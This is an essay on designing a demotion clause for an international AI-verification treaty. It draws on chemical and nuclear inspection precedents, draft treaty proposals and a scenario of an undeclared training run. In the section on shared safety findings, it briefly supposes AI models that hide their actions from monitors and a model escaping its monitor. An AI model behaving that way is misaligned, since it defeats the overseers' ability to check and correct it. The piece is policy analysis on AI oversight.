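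A state that stays under inspection is most likely to obstruct inspectors where they might find something too damaging to admit. Assad's government in Syria tolerated visits to its declared sites but refused all cooperation with the team that named those responsible for attacks. South Africa accepted inspectors at its power station while it made bomb fuel elsewhere. Both had these secrets before they lost any rights, so a milder penalty would hardly have made them more open. The penalty may still have given them an excuse to obstruct, and in Syria it probably made the delays worse.

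How a state obstructs depends on what the other members need from it. Syria used its control of visas. Russia could do the Council of Europe more harm by withholding money, and for a while this worked better than Syria's obstruction ever did. The United States and China could do both under an AI agreement, since they would probably pay much of its budget and control entry to many of its most important sites.

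Inspectors got full access only when a government had decided to give up the weapons. In Syria this took a revolution. South Africa is the more hopeful precedent because the same party stayed in power, but de Klerk no longer thought he needed the bombs. Losing a vote or a Board seat contributed little to either change.

Chemical weapons inspectors can still find evidence after a delay that would be too long for AI inspectors. In August 2025 inspectors in Syria found a chemical warfare agent in rotting, buried barrels, years after Assad's government had hidden it. A developer can finish a dangerous training run within months and copy the model to another site in far less time. If a demoted state delayed a full inspection team for two and a half years, as Syria did, the inspectors might find the data centre empty.

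## A demotion clause for an AI agreement

As far as is publicly known, no agreement in force in December 2026 lets foreign inspectors into AI data centres, so no state has yet had the chance to obstruct them. The drafters of a future agreement could therefore write a demotion clause before any member has a breach to defend.

### Agreements and talks in December 2026

The Council of Europe opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, lets governments leave out their national security activities, and relies on members' own reports. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither has inspectors.

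So far, the United States and China have set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. They did both during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements. The American one calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because President Trump dislikes the term AI, and the Chinese one calls them the AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised the next exchange by November.

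In late November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw both a shared risk and a competition between the two countries. Each would therefore have good reason to check on the other.

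### What inspectors would need

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says verification has to show one state that another is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. The group's report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines five families of possible agreements. It makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions are more robust, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report.

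The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted 15 articles with a commentary. The draft bans any training run, the computation that produces an AI model, above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs above 10^22 need approval. To check this, a technical body would rely on four main sources:

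- **Declared data centres.** Within 120 days, each member registers every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- **Chip tracking.** Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and members give 14 days' notice before moving any.
- **On-site inspection.** Inspectors, cameras and power meters watch how members use the chips. Inspectors can also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.
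- **Interviews.** American and Chinese officials question researchers who have worked on restricted topics. The researcher's own government may watch, which protects the researcher from mistreatment but is unlikely to encourage frankness.

Chip tracking looks feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

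*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must check both that declared computing follows the rules and that no large undeclared computing exists. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker, so excellent cameras in declared data centres are of little use if nobody is looking for hidden data centres. The study describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover both checks. A demoted state could interfere with every layer, some more easily than others.

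| Layer | How it works | How a demoted state could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they run | Tamper with the chips or replace them |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Refuse repairs and upgrades |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up | Refuse repairs and upgrades |
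| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Threaten staff and their families |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Refuse, or coach the staff |
| National intelligence | Other states use satellites, informants and intercepted messages | Hide the activity better |

Equipment already in place could keep reporting for a while if the state stopped issuing visas, as Syria did, so the first three layers are especially valuable after a demotion. But Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get round these layers until engineers solve a long list of technical problems. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but they depend on people the state can punish.

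### Breach and withdrawal in the proposals

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets up an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus and whose first members are the United States and China. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes. The list does not include taking away a vote or a council seat.

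The draft would work badly against either of its two leading members. Because findings require consensus, an accused state with a seat on the Council could block a finding against itself. It could also block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, for the same reason. Even if it agreed to the visit, the inspectors would need its approval. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

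A member can take Protective Actions without the Council's prior approval if it has credible evidence that another state is working towards superintelligence. The draft treats force as a last resort, to be used after sanctions and similar pressure where time allows. But if the suspect were the United States or China, the Council could do nothing and the other country could legally attack. If members could demote the suspect without its consent, they would have a step to take before an attack.

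A member may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must, under supervision, destroy its large chip clusters or move them out of its territory. A government that leaves in order to build more powerful AI is unlikely to do this willingly. The commentary acknowledges that barriers to leaving are hard to make work in practice, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. It mentions tougher options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

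Baker and colleagues do not focus on enforcement, but they list possible responses to a serious breach, including sanctions, export controls, an end to shared benefits, and attacks. They suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. This is useful for a demotion clause because a refusal is much easier to prove than a secret training run.

Another proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would require audits of models, information security and company governance above a set amount of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. A network like this would be fairly easy to adapt to demotion. If a state defected, its institute could lose its role in overseeing audits in other countries, while the other institutes kept overseeing audits in that state.

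### Which rights can go

A right is safe to remove if inspectors would see just as much without it. That covers:

- votes, including any veto;
- seats on the council and its committees;
- senior staff posts in the technical body;
- shared benefits, such as access to jointly owned computing power, models or research money.

Some duties must continue, whatever else happens:

- registers of chips and data centres;
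- entry for inspectors, with visas issued in advance and valid for years;
- cameras, seals and sensors, and visits to repair them;
- a technical contact who works for whoever controls the sites, and who can answer questions and open doors.

The state should also keep two protections. Inspectors must still keep its commercial and military secrets, or it will have good reason to shut them out. It also needs the right to speak when the council discusses its case, so that it can answer the accusations.

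Three other items are harder to sort.

**Shared safety findings.** Suppose tests in one country show that a common training method produces models that hide their actions from their monitors. If the other members keep this from a demoted state, its developers are more likely to build such a model, and the resulting accident might affect other countries. But a full report could also help those developers build stronger systems. The best rule is probably to keep sharing warnings and withhold methods, though a description of how a model escaped its monitor is partly a warning and partly a method. The incident channel should stay open in any case. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not separate the two. It requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China, even if one of them has broken the agreement.

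**Chip supply.** Stopping chip deliveries would hurt a state more than losing its vote and would limit what it could do next. But inspectors learn where chips are partly by following legal sales, so a state that turned to smugglers or built its own factories would be harder to watch. The effect would also be uneven, since China already makes some of its own AI chips and American companies design most of the world's. The draft presumes that members may buy chips and non-members may not. A demoted state that got no chips would be treated like an outsider but would still have to admit inspectors, so it might prefer to leave. A pause on new deliveries, with spare parts still allowed, is safer than a permanent ban.

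**The demoted state's inspectors abroad.** Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10^22 operations, wherever it takes place. A demoted state could reasonably lose this power of approval. But it should still be able to check whether its rivals comply, because a government that can't do so will soon prepare for the worst, and its easiest response is to expel their inspectors. If the other states fear that its inspectors are spies, inspectors from a neutral country could replace them and report to the demoted state.

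### Automatic triggers and votes

A trigger can be automatic only if it depends on a fact that nobody can seriously dispute. Unpaid dues are such a fact at the UN. In an AI agreement, a missed declaration would also qualify, as would a refused inspection, since inspectors either enter within the time allowed or they don't.

But automatic triggers can penalize the wrong states. A small country with three officials in its AI ministry may well file its register late, while a government hiding a major project will take care to file on time, as Syria's government did every month. A state that declares late should therefore lose only its vote. A rival could also abuse the penalty for refusing an inspection by demanding entry to a secret military site just to provoke a refusal. The state could respond by offering another way to settle the question, such as covering sensitive equipment or letting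 a neutral team inspect, and the penalty would apply only if the technical body found the offer inadequate.

Sensor readings are much less suitable as triggers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technical body checks 2,000 data centres every month and one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, which makes 24 false alarms a year. If one real violation occurs each year and the checks have an 80 per cent chance of catching it, only about 3 per cent of alarms are real (0.8 out of 24.8). An agreement that demoted a state at every alarm would punish innocent members about twice a month. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to doubtful signs in stages, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, with more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the chips concerned and partial penalties coming later.

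An undeclared training run cannot trigger demotion automatically, because someone has to judge the evidence. A council of two cannot do this fairly by vote, since the accused can block the decision if both members must agree, and its rival decides alone if the accused may not vote. A larger council helps only if enough of its members belong to neither camp.

A better method is to let a panel of technical experts make the finding, which then takes effect unless the council votes to stop it. Under the World Trade Organization's strong version of this rule, members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. This method makes rivalry less of a problem because no member can convict a rival or acquit an ally on its own.

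An accused state also needs a quick appeal, perhaps within 14 days, to judges who did not take part in the finding. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. An AI agreement could avoid this by letting judges serve until their successors take office. The penalty would have to apply during the appeal, or violators would appeal to gain time. To protect states that turn out to be innocent, the council could postpone decisions on budgets and training limits until the judges have ruled.

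### States too powerful to demote

None of this forces the United States or China to accept a demotion. Either could ignore the finding, keep voting and dare the others to stop counting its vote. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, Executive Council members fund the technical body's regular budget, so a demoted power could also stop paying the inspectors.

Drafters can reduce this problem somewhat. A reserve fund covering two years of costs would keep inspectors working during a dispute. The penalties could also rely on goods that other countries control. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could withhold chips, without a council vote. But the United States has a lot of influence over both, so they would find it much easier to act against China than against the United States.

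The other great power could also respond by breaking the same limit, an option that Baker and colleagues include. The threat may deter a government that fears losing its lead, but carrying it out would mean two dangerous training runs instead of one.

The clause's main effect on a superpower may be an official finding that it broke the agreement. That finding would help other governments justify sanctions at home and might embarrass the superpower. The clause could do much more to a middle-sized state that imports its chips.

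### A ladder of steps

A demotion clause should begin with light penalties and add to them on fixed dates. The periods below are only illustrative.

| Step | When it applies | What the state loses | When it gets this back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It refuses an inspection for 24 hours, or is 14 days late with a declaration | Its vote | 7 days after inspectors complete the visit or receive the declaration |
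| 2 | The refusal lasts 7 days, or experts find a serious breach | Its council seat, senior staff posts and new chip deliveries | 90 days after it stops the breach and opens every site that inspectors name |
| 3 | The refusal lasts 30 days, or experts find a second serious breach within two years | Shared computing power, models and research money | Half after 6 months of full access, the rest after 12 |

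Each right should return on its scheduled date unless the technical body reports that the state has not met the condition. If the council had to vote a state back in, a rival could keep it out forever. Members should not be able to add conditions later.

The conditions have to be things a government can do while staying in power, unlike those that white South Africa and Assad faced. A government could admit inspectors and seal chips without losing power, but it might not survive a public confession. The agreement could let a state correct its declaration without saying why the first version was wrong, since inspectors mainly need to know where the chips are.

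The drawback of fixed dates is that a government might decide a training run is worth 90 days without a council seat. Heavier penalties for repeat offenders help a little, but not if the first run gives the government everything it wanted.

### An undeclared training run

Suppose a member with a council seat starts training a model in an undeclared warehouse, on chips equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres ten times this size but are unsure about one this small. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 1,000 would take about 12 days.

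1. **Day 3.** An engineer uses the technical body's secret reporting channel. Another member asks for an explanation, which the draft requires within five days.
2. **Day 8.** The government replies that the building runs weather forecasts. The technical body calls an inspection, and the government has 24 hours to open the site.
3. **Day 9.** The guards turn the inspectors away, and the state loses its vote automatically.
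4. **Day 12.** The run passes the legal limit.
5. **Day 16.** The refusal has lasted a week, so the state loses its council seat and its chip deliveries.
6. **Day 25.** The government lets the inspectors in. They find the chips and electricity records that don't fit weather forecasting.

This timetable favors the inspectors because it assumes that the engineer comes forward early and that no one on the council can block the visit, although the draft would let the accused state do so. Even so, the demotion does not stop the run, because a state with 10,000 chips would pass the limit in about 28 hours, before anyone had started asking questions.

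The experts would then have to find out whether the government was behind the run or a company had acted alone. The draft requires a government that discovers an illegal run to halt and report it. A government that does this promptly should escape demotion, because otherwise it would have a reason to help the company hide the run. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a failure to report as a sign that the government was involved. Here the government also lied about the building, which makes its guilt fairly clear.

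To regain its rights, the state would have to hand over the training code and records and let inspectors seal the chips, test the model and interview the people who built it. The warehouse's builders and suppliers could also help, since they would know how many chips went into it and whether others went elsewhere.

No condition can completely undo the training run. Inspectors can count chemical shells and watch workers destroy them, but a state can keep a copy of a trained model on a few disks in a drawer, even if it really does delete the copy in the warehouse.

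That is a good reason to keep inspecting the state's declared data centres after the breach. Running a model at scale, for example as thousands of agents doing military research, takes far more chips than storing it, so inspectors there would have some chance of noticing. However, Baker and colleagues warn that a powerful model might be dangerous even in small-scale use, which most of their methods would probably miss.

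### Whether a lost vote matters

The threat of losing its vote would not deter a government that expects a decisive lead in AI. If the new system could break its rivals' codes or design better weapons, a council seat would be worth very little in comparison. The gain would outweigh any penalty light enough that the state would accept it rather than leave the agreement.

Defenders of demotion can reply that it has another purpose. Unlike expulsion, it lets the other members respond at once and keep monitoring the state while they prepare heavier measures. In that time they could cut off supplies, agree on sanctions, strengthen their computer defences and find out how far the project has got.

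The value of this time depends on the length of the run. A run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit, would take 10,000 H100s about four months. Members that discovered the run in the first month would have time to act, and reports from the state's other data centres would show whether the state was moving more chips into the project. Members would have almost no time to act in the 12-day case.

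The reply is also weak because the state has more reason to expel inspectors as the heavier measures get closer, since an attacker could use the inspectors' lists of sites to choose targets. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before American and British bombing in December 1998, and Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost four years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. Members should therefore expect to lose inspections around the time they begin to use force, and perhaps sooner.

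The violator can also use the weeks of delay to copy the model and move its chips, while governments that dislike confrontation may convince themselves that the demotion is enough. To limit this risk, members could agree on the heavier measures and set dates for them when they sign the treaty, so that sanctions follow step 3 without new negotiations.

To deal with a fast run, they would also need a way to stop the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires members to switch off AI hardware when the technical body cannot be sure how they are using it, but either great power can veto the body's decisions. Without that veto, an order to switch off could take effect on the day a state refused an inspection. The order would work only where inspectors or built-in locks could enforce it, so it would not stop chips in an undeclared warehouse that had neither.
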